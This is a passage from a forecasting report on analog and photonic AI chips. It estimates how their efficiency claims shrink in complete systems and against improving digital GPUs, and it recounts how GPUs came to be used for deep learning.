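If chips moved through the levels twice as fast as NASA's technologies, the three percentiles would fall to 1.4, 4.1 and 12 years. Assuming an 85% chance of completing each step, the probability of reaching level 9 would rise from 9% to 22% by the end of 2030, and from 24% to 37% by the end of 2035. Volume deployment would come later, since a few hundred boards in steady use can satisfy level 9.

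## Checking whether a chip's gain survives in a complete system

A chip could pass every readiness level on schedule and still not sell, because customers want a complete system that runs their models faster or more cheaply. That system includes memory, networking, cooling and ordinary digital processors. A gain measured on one component tends to shrink in the full system, and outsiders can often use a few published numbers to estimate by how much.

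Aifer and colleagues compare new hardware with the best digital hardware, often a GPU, using two ratios for the same algorithm:

- R_T = runtime on the digital hardware ÷ runtime on the new hardware
- R_E = energy used by the digital hardware ÷ energy used by the new hardware

A ratio above 1 favors the new hardware. Their minimum test requires one ratio to exceed 1, but they also suggest a stricter test that requires both to, because designers can trade time for energy. Suppose a GPU answers a request in 5 seconds using 100 joules, and an analog system takes 10 seconds and 20 joules. The energy ratio, R_E, is 5, but the time ratio, R_T, is 0.5. The analog system might suit a company that processes documents overnight, but not one that runs a chatbot. A GPU also uses less energy per operation at a lower clock speed and voltage, so a fair comparison would let the GPU take 10 seconds too.

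### Amdahl's law

An analog chip usually takes over only part of the work. If that part accounts for a share *x* of the original runtime, and the chip runs it *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − x) + x/s)

This is Amdahl's law. If the chip speeds up 95% of the runtime 100-fold, the whole job runs about 17 times faster, because 1/(0.05 + 0.0095) ≈ 17. Even an infinitely fast chip would make the job only 1/0.05 = 20 times faster. The same formula works for energy if *x* is a share of energy, as in the 17-fold saving calculated earlier for Mythic.

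| Share of runtime accelerated | Speedup if that part runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 88% | 4.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a chip speeds up 95% of a system's original running time by a factor of 100, the whole system runs 16.8 times faster. Increasing the chip's gain to 1,000-fold raises the overall speedup only to 19.6. Keeping the gain at 100-fold and raising the accelerated share to 99% would triple the overall speedup to about 50.

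The formula leaves out the time spent passing data between the new chip and the digital one. If that adds 5% of the original runtime, the 17-fold speedup drops to about ninefold.

Companies often quote the share of operations that their chip accelerates rather than the share of running time, which determines the speedup of the whole system. EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, says matrix multiplication makes up 95% to 99% of inference operations, but a GPU that is generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory. That waiting counts toward the accelerated share only if the new chip removes it.

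The share can change, as Aifer and colleagues point out, because developers can redesign a model so that more of its work suits the new hardware. Transformers caught on partly because they suit GPUs, and Extropic is trying such a redesign with its Z1T network. But the customer then has to adopt a new model as well as a new chip, and that model has to be as good as the ones others keep improving.

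### What converters cost

In ISAAC, a well-known analog accelerator design, the circuits around the arrays use about half the energy and a third of the area, according to an analysis that *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites. The analog-to-digital converters are the largest single item.

Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, use a formula fitted to published designs. The energy of one conversion at *B* effective bits (the precision left after noise) is

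E = (k₁B + k₂ × 4^B) × V²

where *V* is the supply voltage. For a 28-nanometer process at 0.9 volts, k₁ is 100 femtofarads and k₂ is 1 attofarad, which is 100,000 times smaller. The first term dominates at low precision and grows slowly. The second comes from thermal noise and quadruples with every extra bit. They are about equal at 10 bits.

In the table, each conversion reads a column of 256 cells, so 256 multiplications share its energy. The table's last column shows the best efficiency a chip could reach if only these converters used power. It counts each multiplication and its addition as two operations, as Rojkov and colleagues do.

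| Effective bits | Energy per conversion (picojoules) | Energy per multiplication (femtojoules) | Ceiling (TOPS per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 1,050 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 2.7 | 730 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 6.5 | 310 |
| 12 | 14.6 | 57 | 35 |
| 13 | 55.4 | 216 | 9 |

The 13-bit row is plausible. If each cell stores one of 32 levels (5 bits), a column of 256 cells can produce about 32 × 256 = 8,192 different totals, and telling them all apart takes 13 bits. At that precision, the converters alone would limit the chip to about 9 TOPS per watt. *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023) gives a range of 1 to 10 TOPS per watt for the AI chips then on sale.

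Designers therefore read the totals less precisely and accept some error. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) analyzes three circuit types. In two of them, energy per conversion grows with the square of the number of cells if the converter keeps every bit of the total, but only in proportion to the number of cells if it keeps just the bits needed for the result. As the array grows, converter energy per multiplication therefore rises in the first case and stays the same in the second.

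The sizes of a network's layers matter too. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models four versions of one accelerator. The smallest sums up to 128 values and reads the total with 6 bits, and the largest sums up to 8,192 and reads it with 9. Long sums saved energy on large layers because each conversion covered more work. Small layers couldn't fill the long columns, so the precise converters wasted energy. Over a whole image network, the two middle versions used the least energy. The paper also reports that published converters with the same basic specifications can differ in energy by orders of magnitude, so a formula like the one above gives a trend, and a particular chip may do much worse.

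Language models are a difficult case because a few of the values passing through them are far larger than the rest. Rojkov and colleagues tested designs against a distribution in which 1% of the inputs were outliers, up to 50 times the range of the others. A converter that covers the outliers needs roughly log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 more bits to still resolve the ordinary values. Their proposed circuit, which they haven't built, rescales each value before the analog sum. In their model, the converter then needs at least 1.5 fewer bits, and more than 6 fewer with outliers, but the energy saving at a common 4-bit format is 23%.

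As precision falls, the energy used by digital multipliers drops faster than the energy used by converters. The energy of a digital multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 4 cuts it to about a quarter. By the formula above, the same change cuts a converter's energy by only a bit more than half, from 0.70 to 0.32 picojoules. Low-precision formats therefore make analog accuracy good enough for more models, but they also reduce the energy used by competing digital hardware.

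### Weights that change and weights that drift

Writing a number into an analog cell uses energy, so an array saves energy overall only if it uses the number enough times before replacing it. If a write uses energy *W* and each analog multiplication saves *S* compared with a digital one, the array has to use each stored number more than *W/S* times. For example, if a write uses 100 picojoules and each multiplication saves 1, the array has to use the number more than 100 times. A feed-forward weight easily passes that threshold, because the model uses it for every token of every customer's request.

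Attention is harder because the model computes new numbers (keys and values) for each token, stores them, and uses them once in each layer for every later token it generates. In the example, storing a token's numbers would be worthwhile only if the model generated another 100 tokens, so it would never be worthwhile for the last tokens of an answer. The next conversation would then overwrite all the stored numbers. Li and colleagues note that the candidate memory devices require compromises among endurance, speed and controllability.

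A company can leave attention to a digital chip, but the time spent on attention then limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). In the transformer tests described earlier, feed-forward layers took about 88% of the running time, so accelerating only those layers could make the whole system at most about 8.3 times faster. Attention takes a larger share of the time as the text gets longer, so this limit would be lower for long documents.

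Many designers avoid the problem by building analog multiplication around SRAM, the fast memory inside ordinary processors. SRAM is quick to rewrite, and its digital bits don't drift. According to Rojkov and colleagues, practical designs have largely settled on it because it is reliable and easy to manufacture. However, SRAM takes up so much chip area that a large model doesn't fit, so the model's weights have to come from external memory, a transfer that in-memory computing was supposed to eliminate.

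Designs that store weights in resistive or phase-change cells can hold more of them, but the stored values drift, and recalibration takes the array out of service for a while. The larger risk in reading a claim is that the chip was tested just after programming, when it is most accurate. A fair efficiency figure would include accuracy and energy use after weeks of operation.

### The EN100, from array to card

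EnCharge's EN100, which has no confirmed sales yet, shows how much less efficient a finished product can be than its computing array. Verma cites 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication in publicly reported chips of this kind, and calls that 15 to 30 times better than digital. The EN100 card delivers at least 200 TOPS at about 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt by Peddie's calculation. The larger four-chip card delivers 1,000 TOPS at 40 watts, or 25 TOPS per watt.

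At 150 TOPS per watt, 200 TOPS would take 1.3 watts. If the EN100's arrays are about that efficient, the other 6.9 watts, or 84% of the card's power, go to memory, control circuits and moving data. Arrays that used no power would then raise the card's efficiency only from 24 to about 29 TOPS per watt.

Verma's comparison implies 5 to 10 TOPS per watt for digital matrix multiplication. If that range also described complete digital cards, the EN100 would be 2.4 to 4.8 times more efficient, which is still a useful lead for a laptop. If it covers only the digital arithmetic, complete digital cards would be less efficient than that and the EN100's lead would be larger. EnCharge claims up to 20 times the performance per watt of competing products but hasn't published the workload it used, and the precision of the 200 TOPS figure is also unclear.

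For language models, memory bandwidth is a tighter limit than power. The card reads its memory at up to 68 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 7 gigabytes. If the weights stream from that memory, the card has to read all of them to produce each token, which limits it to roughly 10 tokens per second (68 divided by 7). For the four-chip card running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, Peddie gives about 8 tokens per second (272 gigabytes per second divided by 35 gigabytes).

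Each token needs about 14 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 10 tokens per second uses about 0.14 TOPS, less than a thousandth of what the card can do. A digital accelerator with the same memory would have the same speed limit, so R_T for this job would be about 1 however fast the analog arrays were. The analog card might still use less energy.

The result is much better when many tokens share each reading of the weights, as when the model reads a long prompt. Loading the 7 gigabytes takes about 0.1 seconds, during which the card could do the arithmetic for nearly 1,500 tokens. The card would therefore suit long documents, or image networks, which apply a small set of weights at many positions in the picture. Whether EnCharge's 20-fold claim is reasonable depends heavily on which job the company had in mind.

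### The digital chips alongside

GPUs have the same trouble with memory when they generate text. *SHIP* (2026) describes how Groq, a maker of digital chips, avoided it by keeping models in SRAM spread over thousands of linked chips, a system that serves hundreds of billions of tokens a day. An analog company could do the same, but it would need a very large number of chips and a fast network between them. Photonic companies also lack an easy solution. Lightmatter wrote in 2025 that scalable memory comparable to today's DRAM remained "a significant and unresolved challenge".

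Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with beams of light passing through lenses, makes Iris servers that handle prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the prompt and which depends mostly on arithmetic. Ordinary silicon handles decode, which generates the answer one token at a time and depends mostly on memory bandwidth. In a November 2026 press release on Photonics Online, *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, the company claims at least 16 times better energy efficiency per inference than silicon-only systems.

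By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold gain is possible only if the chip takes over work that used at least 1 − 1/16, or about 94%, of the energy, assuming the remaining digital work uses as much energy as before. Prefill might use that much when a model reads a long report and writes one paragraph about it, but it is very unlikely to do so when a chatbot answers a short question at length. The claim may be true of some customers' work, but a forecaster shouldn't apply it to inference in general. When Lumai announced the Iris servers, DataCentreNews UK noted that a related claim, of up to 90% less energy, came without independent benchmarking.

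### ARIA's tests at rack scale

Britain's research agency ARIA is paying for independent measurements that would settle whether a chip's gain survives in a complete system. According to *Scaling Compute* (2026), ARIA launched the program of that name in 2024 to find out whether new hardware could cut the cost of running large-scale AI more than 1,000-fold. The program began with 12 research projects on networks, new ways of computing, and software that simulates complete systems.

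By Amdahl's law, a 1,000-fold reduction would require the new technologies to replace at least 99.9% of the present cost. Better arithmetic alone can't do that, because memory, networking, power supplies and buildings would also have to become almost free. Using less electricity wouldn't be enough either. If electricity were a tenth of a system's lifetime cost, cutting its use tenfold would lower the total by only 9%. In 2023 Bramhavar, who directs the program, said he wanted technologies that either improved data movement along with arithmetic or worked at a large enough scale to spread the overhead of moving data. After consulting experts, he concluded that analysis of whole systems was "highly undervalued".

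ARIA later committed £50 million to the Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed run by the nonprofit CommonAI, and in June 2026 the British government promised at least £20 million more. The Lab plans to build a new experimental rack every six months. Each rack includes one unproven technology, runs real workloads, and can be compared with commercial systems. The first three clusters test:

- whether cheap or older GPUs can serve models well when each one handles a few of the model's layers and passes the result on
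- whether software can divide a job among different kinds of accelerators
- whether switches that route data as light can remove bottlenecks between chips

None of the three evaluates an unconventional computing chip, but they cover things such a chip would need. For example, an analog accelerator that handles only feed-forward layers will depend on a fast network and on software that divides the work.

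ARIA also funds TEAS, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London released in September (EPCC, *TEAS Bench*, 2026). It runs realistic tasks with prompts of natural length, including tasks in which a model calls other software. It measures the time the whole system takes, including the wait for that software, and calculates what the hardware would cost to rent or buy. So far it covers only digital chips, from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras.

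TEAS would need some changes to judge analog hardware fairly. It does not yet include measured energy, though this is planned, and low energy use is the main selling point of most unconventional chips. It also uses accuracy only to confirm that a run finished cleanly. That is reasonable for digital chips, which all give nearly the same answers, but noise in an analog chip could make its answers slightly worse even if every run finished.

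As of December 5, 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent rack-scale measurement of an analog, photonic or thermodynamic chip running AI models. The closest is a plan. The Lab's own page, ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, now lists a fourth cluster for optical computing, with Lumai as partner, and the November press release says that ARIA "will deploy" the Iris servers. ARIA's chief science and technology officer calls Lumai's the most mature optical platform the agency evaluated. CommonAI chose a data-center company to host the Lab only in October, according to *CommonAI selects Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab* (2026), so results are unlikely before 2027. (Digital neuromorphic chips are a separate case, since research groups have built large machines from them.)

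A good result from the Lumai rack should raise a forecaster's probability for optical inference considerably, because the rack would test memory, software and cooling together. If no results appear long after the rack starts running, that should lower the probability slightly. Artificial Analysis, which publishes independent benchmarks of servers, racks and clusters, is another place to look for results.

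### A checklist for efficiency claims

1. Find out whether the number is a measurement, a simulation or a projection, like Microsoft's 500 TOPS per watt.
2. Check what the power figure covers: the array, the chip, the card, the server or the rack. If it covers only the array, expect a large drop. The EN100's was about sixfold, though that is one case.
3. Look for the precision and the accuracy together. A chip can look very efficient at 4 bits and then need 8 to give acceptable answers.
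4. Identify the model, the length of the prompts and answers, and the number of users served at once.
5. Identify the digital product in the comparison, its release date and its settings. A GPU that serves one user at a time, or that came out three years ago, is an easy opponent.
6. Calculate the share of the work that the claim requires. A gain of *G* needs a share of at least 1 − 1/G, so a 20-fold gain needs 95%.
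7. For language models, divide the memory bandwidth by the size of the weights. The answer is the most tokens per second that one user can get if the weights stream from that memory.
8. For chips that store weights in analog cells, ask how long after programming the test took place and how many chips it covered.
9. Check whether R_T and R_E come from the same run. Some companies quote the speed from a fast mode and the energy from a slow one.
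10. Find out who did the measuring, and whether anybody outside the company has repeated it.

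## Allowing for progress in digital chips before launch

An efficiency claim can pass every check on that list and still be out of date, because it compares the new chip with digital hardware that was on sale at the time of the measurement. Customers will compare it with the digital baseline of its launch year, meaning the best conventional hardware they can buy then. If digital hardware improves by a fraction *g* each year and the new design stays the same, an advantage of *A* shrinks to A / (1+g)^T after *T* years. Buyers may also demand a margin *M*, such as twice the performance per watt, before they switch. The advantage has shrunk to that margin when A / (1+g)^T = M, so the longest delay the product can afford is

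T = ln(A/M) / ln(1+g)

If *g* is 40% a year, a 10-fold advantage disappears in 6.8 years and a 3-fold advantage in 3.3 years. If buyers want at least a 2-fold advantage, a 3-fold advantage falls below that threshold after 1.2 years.

The 2-fold margin is an assumption, but some margin is realistic because switching takes engineers' time even when the supplier stays the same. According to Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, programmers had to rewrite their low-level code from scratch when Nvidia moved from Hopper, the generation of the H100, to Blackwell. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, can run Blackwell's code, so staying with Nvidia now takes less work and a newcomer has to offer a larger advantage.

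EnCharge's EN100 has an estimated lead of 2.4 to 4.8 times over digital cards, which a few years' delay could greatly reduce. If that was the lead at the launch in May 2025, and laptop chips improve by 40% a year, it will be 1.0 to 2.0 times by the end of 2027, when Verma expects larger deployments. Another year's delay would reduce it to between 0.7 and 1.4 times.

The same formula, A = M(1+g)^T, gives the advantage a new project needs. With a 2-fold margin (M), 40% yearly progress (g) and the 26 to 53 months that an ordinary chip takes to reach volume production (T), a design started now has to beat today's best hardware by a factor of about 4 to 9.

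All this assumes that the new design does not improve, which is true between tape-out and volume production. Over several product generations it would improve too, at some rate *h*, so (1+g)/(1+h) would replace 1+g. If *h* were 30% and *g* 40%, a 10-fold lead would take 31 years to disappear. Most of these companies have yet to sell a first generation, so there is hardly any evidence about *h*.

### Current rates of improvement

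The 40% comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which tracks leading GPUs and TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives about the same rate in 2026. Performance per dollar has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar has improved in jumps. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a later Blackwell product, offered 2.3 times the peak performance per dollar of the H100. A startup that planned its product against the H100 and launched just after the GB300 would have lost more than half its expected lead at once.

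Nvidia could also cut its prices. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for Google's chips but what customers pay for Nvidia's. If Nvidia halved its prices in response to a rival, the rival's *T* would shrink by 1.7 years at 49% yearly progress.

The advantage and the rate of progress have to be in the same unit, because a large saving in energy can be a small saving in cost. The earlier example, with electricity at a tenth of a system's lifetime cost, is realistic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A data center that can't get more power from the grid would value energy savings much more.

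Smaller transistors account for little of the roughly 5,000-fold gain in Nvidia's single-chip inference performance over 12 years, according to a breakdown that Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, gave in slides for the National Academies.

| Source of gain | Gain over 12 years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32-fold | 33% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 23% |
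| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometers | 3-fold | 10% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2-fold | 6% |
| Larger chips | 2-fold | 6% |

Efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same period, or 81% a year. Without the 32-fold gain from number formats, it would have risen about 39-fold, or 36% a year. That is close to Epoch AI's 40%, as expected, because Epoch AI reports efficiency in 16-bit operations. Its per-dollar measure multiplies operations by their bit width, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as progress. Neither of Epoch AI's rates therefore includes much of the gain from lower precision, and neither includes gains from software.

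Software improvements can make the same hardware much faster. Nvidia reports results for its GB300 system on MLPerf, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In April 2026 the system ran the DeepSeek-R1 language model 2.77 times faster in one test and 1.68 times faster in another than it had about six months earlier. The cloud company Nebius achieved the largest gain. The older model Llama 3.1 405B ran 1.52 and 1.21 times faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* attributes the improvement to faster basic operations, processing prompts separately from generating answers, and using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

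Software improves fastest when a machine and a model are new, so squaring 2.77 to get a yearly rate of almost eightfold would be a mistake. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, software alone still improved performance by a factor of up to 1.6 in the September 2026 round. In that round, Vera Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput, a year after the GB300's debut.

Ibarra and colleagues found a smaller gap at the speeds most users get. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. The Rubin figures came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack. CoreWeave and Nvidia advertised a 10-fold gain by comparing Rubin with the GB200, an earlier Blackwell product, running 2025 software. Rubin costs more to own,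 so its cost per token improved less than its output per megawatt, by about 1.5-fold against the GB200 at ordinary speeds.

The largest current claim is in Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, which compares Rubin with the GB300 on recorded coding sessions. Such ratios become very large near the older machine's top speed, where it can serve very few users, so a forecaster should discount Nvidia's best case as heavily as a startup's.

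Performance on real workloads seems to improve more than peak specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The table below therefore includes a 100% rate, which matches Rubin's gain per megawatt at ordinary speeds. It also includes a 10% rate for the case where only the manufacturing process improves. Each entry is the number of years until the advantage runs out.

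| Yearly digital gain | 3-fold, tie is enough | 3-fold, buyers want 2-fold | 10-fold, tie is enough | 10-fold, buyers want 2-fold | 100-fold, buyers want 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41.0 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| 49% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

Digital chips could double in performance every year for a decade, as Nvidia's single chips roughly did over the 12 years Dally covers. But those gains relied heavily on changes in number formats, and assuming the same rate for efficiency would be bold. For launches in the next three or four years, 40% to 60% a year seems a reasonable central range, with 100% a serious possibility for language-model inference.

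### How much conventional chips have left

Makers of unconventional hardware can reply that digital progress is about to slow. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit of that progress for CMOS processors, the ordinary digital chips. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. In their model, a 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors at a supply voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, and each transistor uses at least several times the thermodynamic minimum energy. They then ran a simulation using values drawn at random from such ranges.

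The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for precision. It is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, and Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold. If efficiency improved by 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, it would reach 50 times the H100's level by about 2034, 200 times by about 2038 and 1,000 times by about 2043.

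Progress could slow well before it reaches the limit. The model counts wires inside the arithmetic unit but leaves out access to external memory, which uses much of the energy in a real system. Ho and colleagues also cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. Smaller number formats can add little more, since they have already gone from 32 bits to 4. Dally told The Next Platform that simply halving the precision from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy drop sharply.

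However, Nvidia's engineers have found ways around that. Dally's team built a digital test chip that reached nearly 100 TOPS per watt, against about 10 for Hopper, with better rounding methods. That isn't far below the 150 TOPS per watt that Verma cites for analog arrays, and comparing two laboratory chips is fairer than comparing an analog prototype with a digital product. Rubin can now store weights at about 3.1 bits each, using 3-bit indexes into a table of eight values shared by a block of 512 weights. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this cuts the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 to 1,090 gigabytes. The GPU then fetches less data from memory, which is the saving that analog in-memory computing was supposed to provide. The model's accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the eight values.

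The data show no slowdown in digital chips so far, but a slowdown would make an advantage over them last much longer. If digital chips improved by only 10% a year from now on, a 10-fold advantage with a 2-fold margin would last 17 years instead of about 5. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) links the end of Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) to the spread of specialized chips, and the same reasoning would favor analog and photonic ones. Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to analog, optical, in-memory or reversible computing, so those could in principle exceed it.

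The slowdown has to come early enough to help, though. Suppose digital chips improve by 40% a year until the end of 2031 and 10% a year afterwards. A 10-fold advantage measured today would fall to 1.9 by then, too small for a buyer who wants a 2-fold margin. A 100-fold advantage would fall to 19 and stay above 2 for another 23 years. A slowdown in the 2030s would therefore help designs that have very large gains or are still improving, but would do little for a 10-fold prototype from 2026.

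### Changing models

AI models also change while a chip is in development. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and by July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues described it as no longer widely used. When MLCommons revised its inference suite for April 2026, it added tests for video generation and for models that combine images with text, and replaced its recommendation model with a transformer-based one.

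Engineers can reprogram an analog array with new weights, but a change in a model's structure can be a much worse problem. GPT-3 used all its weights for every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. One of these, GLM-5, has 744 billion weights, of which about 42 billion, or 6%, take part in producing each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. An analog system would have to hold all 744 billion in its arrays, and the average array would be idle for 94% of tokens. The system would need about 18 times as much array for each multiplication as with a model that uses every weight. A GPU also has to store all the weights, but it keeps them in cheaper memory and fetches only the ones it needs.

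Long conversations also make it harder for prompt reading to use 94% of the energy, as Lumai's 16-fold claim for its optical servers requires, because the system can reuse stored results from earlier turns and process only the new tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware this way by replaying coding sessions that grow past 100,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis has built a similar test with a median input of 140,000 tokens, of which up to 99.2% are reusable, leaving as few as about 1,100 new tokens to read.

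A modest shift in the workload can reduce an unconventional chip's advantage as much as years of digital progress would. If a chip speeds up 95% of the work 100-fold, the whole workload runs 17 times as fast. If a new kind of model cuts that share to 80%, the overall speedup falls to 4.8-fold. Digital chips improving 40% a year would take 3.7 years to reduce the advantage by the same factor of about 3.5.

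General improvements in models don't reduce a photonic chip's advantage over digital chips if both can run the improved models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5- to 10-fold a year, from better hardware and algorithms combined. Most of the algorithmic part would also help a photonic chip that could run the new models. A chip that couldn't run them would have to compete against the whole price decline, which would erase its 10-fold advantage in 1.0 to 1.4 years.

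GPUs are much less vulnerable than analog hardware to a wrong guess about which features customers will use. Ibarra and colleagues recall that Nvidia's 2020 Ampere chips could skip half of a model's weights, but nobody used the feature because it required pruning and retraining the model. The chips still sold well because everything else on them worked. Analog hardware that needs retrained models requires similar work from customers, and it has fewer other useful features if they won't do that work.

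Software can also give GPUs some of the benefits of specialized hardware. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, which compiles a whole model into one program that runs continuously on the GPU. On eight B200 GPUs, it produced 340 tokens per second for a single user, three times the best conventional result at the same 8-bit precision. It handles only one request at a time, and a change to the model's attention or routing would invalidate much of the compiled program. If that happened, a cloud company could immediately return the GPUs to ordinary work, whereas the owner of a specialized chip would have to wait for a new compiler or chip. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT commercially.

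A forecaster can test a company's exposure by recalculating its advantage for a mixture-of-experts model, a long coding session and an ordinary chat. The forecaster can also check whether the company's chip has run a competitive model released after the chip's tape-out, because the designers couldn't have fitted the hardware to that model in advance.

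## How GPUs came to be used for deep learning

Running a neural network on a GPU was unusual in 2004, and researchers had to write the arithmetic as instructions for drawing pictures. GPUs became the usual hardware for image recognition about nine years later. Papers from those years give dates and speed-ups, which a forecaster can use to work out how long each step took and which of the GPU's advantages a photonic or analog chip would share.

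### Neural networks on gaming cards

By the early 2000s, programmers could write shaders, short programs that a GPU ran for every pixel it drew. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used shaders to run a small network that finds text in images. They stored the matrices of weights and inputs as textures, the images that a GPU normally wraps around objects in a game, then drew a rectangle whose pixels held the product of the two matrices. On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro graphics card, the job ran about 20 times faster than on an unspecified ordinary processor (CPU). The bottleneck was handling the data. Creating the textures took 88% of the GPU's time, while the calculation itself was about 190 times faster than on the CPU.

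A more careful test a year later gave a much smaller gain. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network to read handwritten digits. At the largest size they tried, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra was 3.3 times as fast as their own CPU code. But Intel's optimized math library made the CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as the improved CPU code, and on the smallest network the CPU was faster. An ATI card was 7 times as fast as the basic code, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers, and the network trained on it made about twice as many errors. 24-bit numbers were precise enough to run a network that was already trained. Analog chips have the same problem with training today, at much lower precision.

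GPUs were also hard to program. The two-layer network needed about twenty different shaders. In November 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers write for its GPUs in a version of the programming language C. CUDA first ran on the GeForce 8800, which Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) described as aimed initially at "hardcore gamers", with cards at $599 and $449. In its announcement, Nvidia (2006) listed product design, oil and gas exploration and game physics among the uses, but not neural networks. Nvidia (2007) added bioscience and financial modeling when it released a public beta in February 2007. The production version, Nvidia's CUDA 1.0, came out around the launch of Tesla, a line of GPU products for use in data centers and at desks.

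The gains then became much larger. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a GeForce GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running the fastest math library they could find. The GPU was 13 times as fast on their smallest fully connected network and 73 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million weights. Processing a million examples with the largest network took 29 minutes on the GPU and about 35 hours on the CPU. They also cut the training time of a 100-million-weight model from several weeks to about a day. Comparable published models at the time had fewer than 4 million weights.

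That April, Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto used CUDA to write a classifier for 32-by-32-pixel images. He reported in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) that convolutions, which slide small grids of weights across an image and took 90% of the training time, ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. His network trained in about 20 minutes but classified only 58% of test images correctly, compared with 65% for his best result with other methods.

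In 2010, a network trained on a GPU set an accuracy record for recognizing handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks of up to 12 million weights with backpropagation, a method already decades old. Training ran 40 times faster on the GPU than on the CPU. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train on the GPU, which would have been roughly six months on the CPU. It misread 35 of 10,000 digits, compared with 39 for the previous record. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms, but an improvement of four digits is weak evidence for that.

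Much stronger evidence came two years later, when Krizhevsky's team entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, which gave competitors about 1.2 million photographs to sort into 1,000 categories. According to Nvidia (2015), the team trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards in five to six days. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 16% of images, compared with 26% for the 2011 winner. Rob Fergus of New York University called the result "a big surprise" (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*). GPUs then became widespread in the contest, and teams using them won several of its tasks in 2013 and 2014.

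### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

Google had discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centers since 2006, but saw no need because the few suitable programs could run on spare computers at almost no cost (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). That changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running its speech recognition neural networks would require it to double its data centers.

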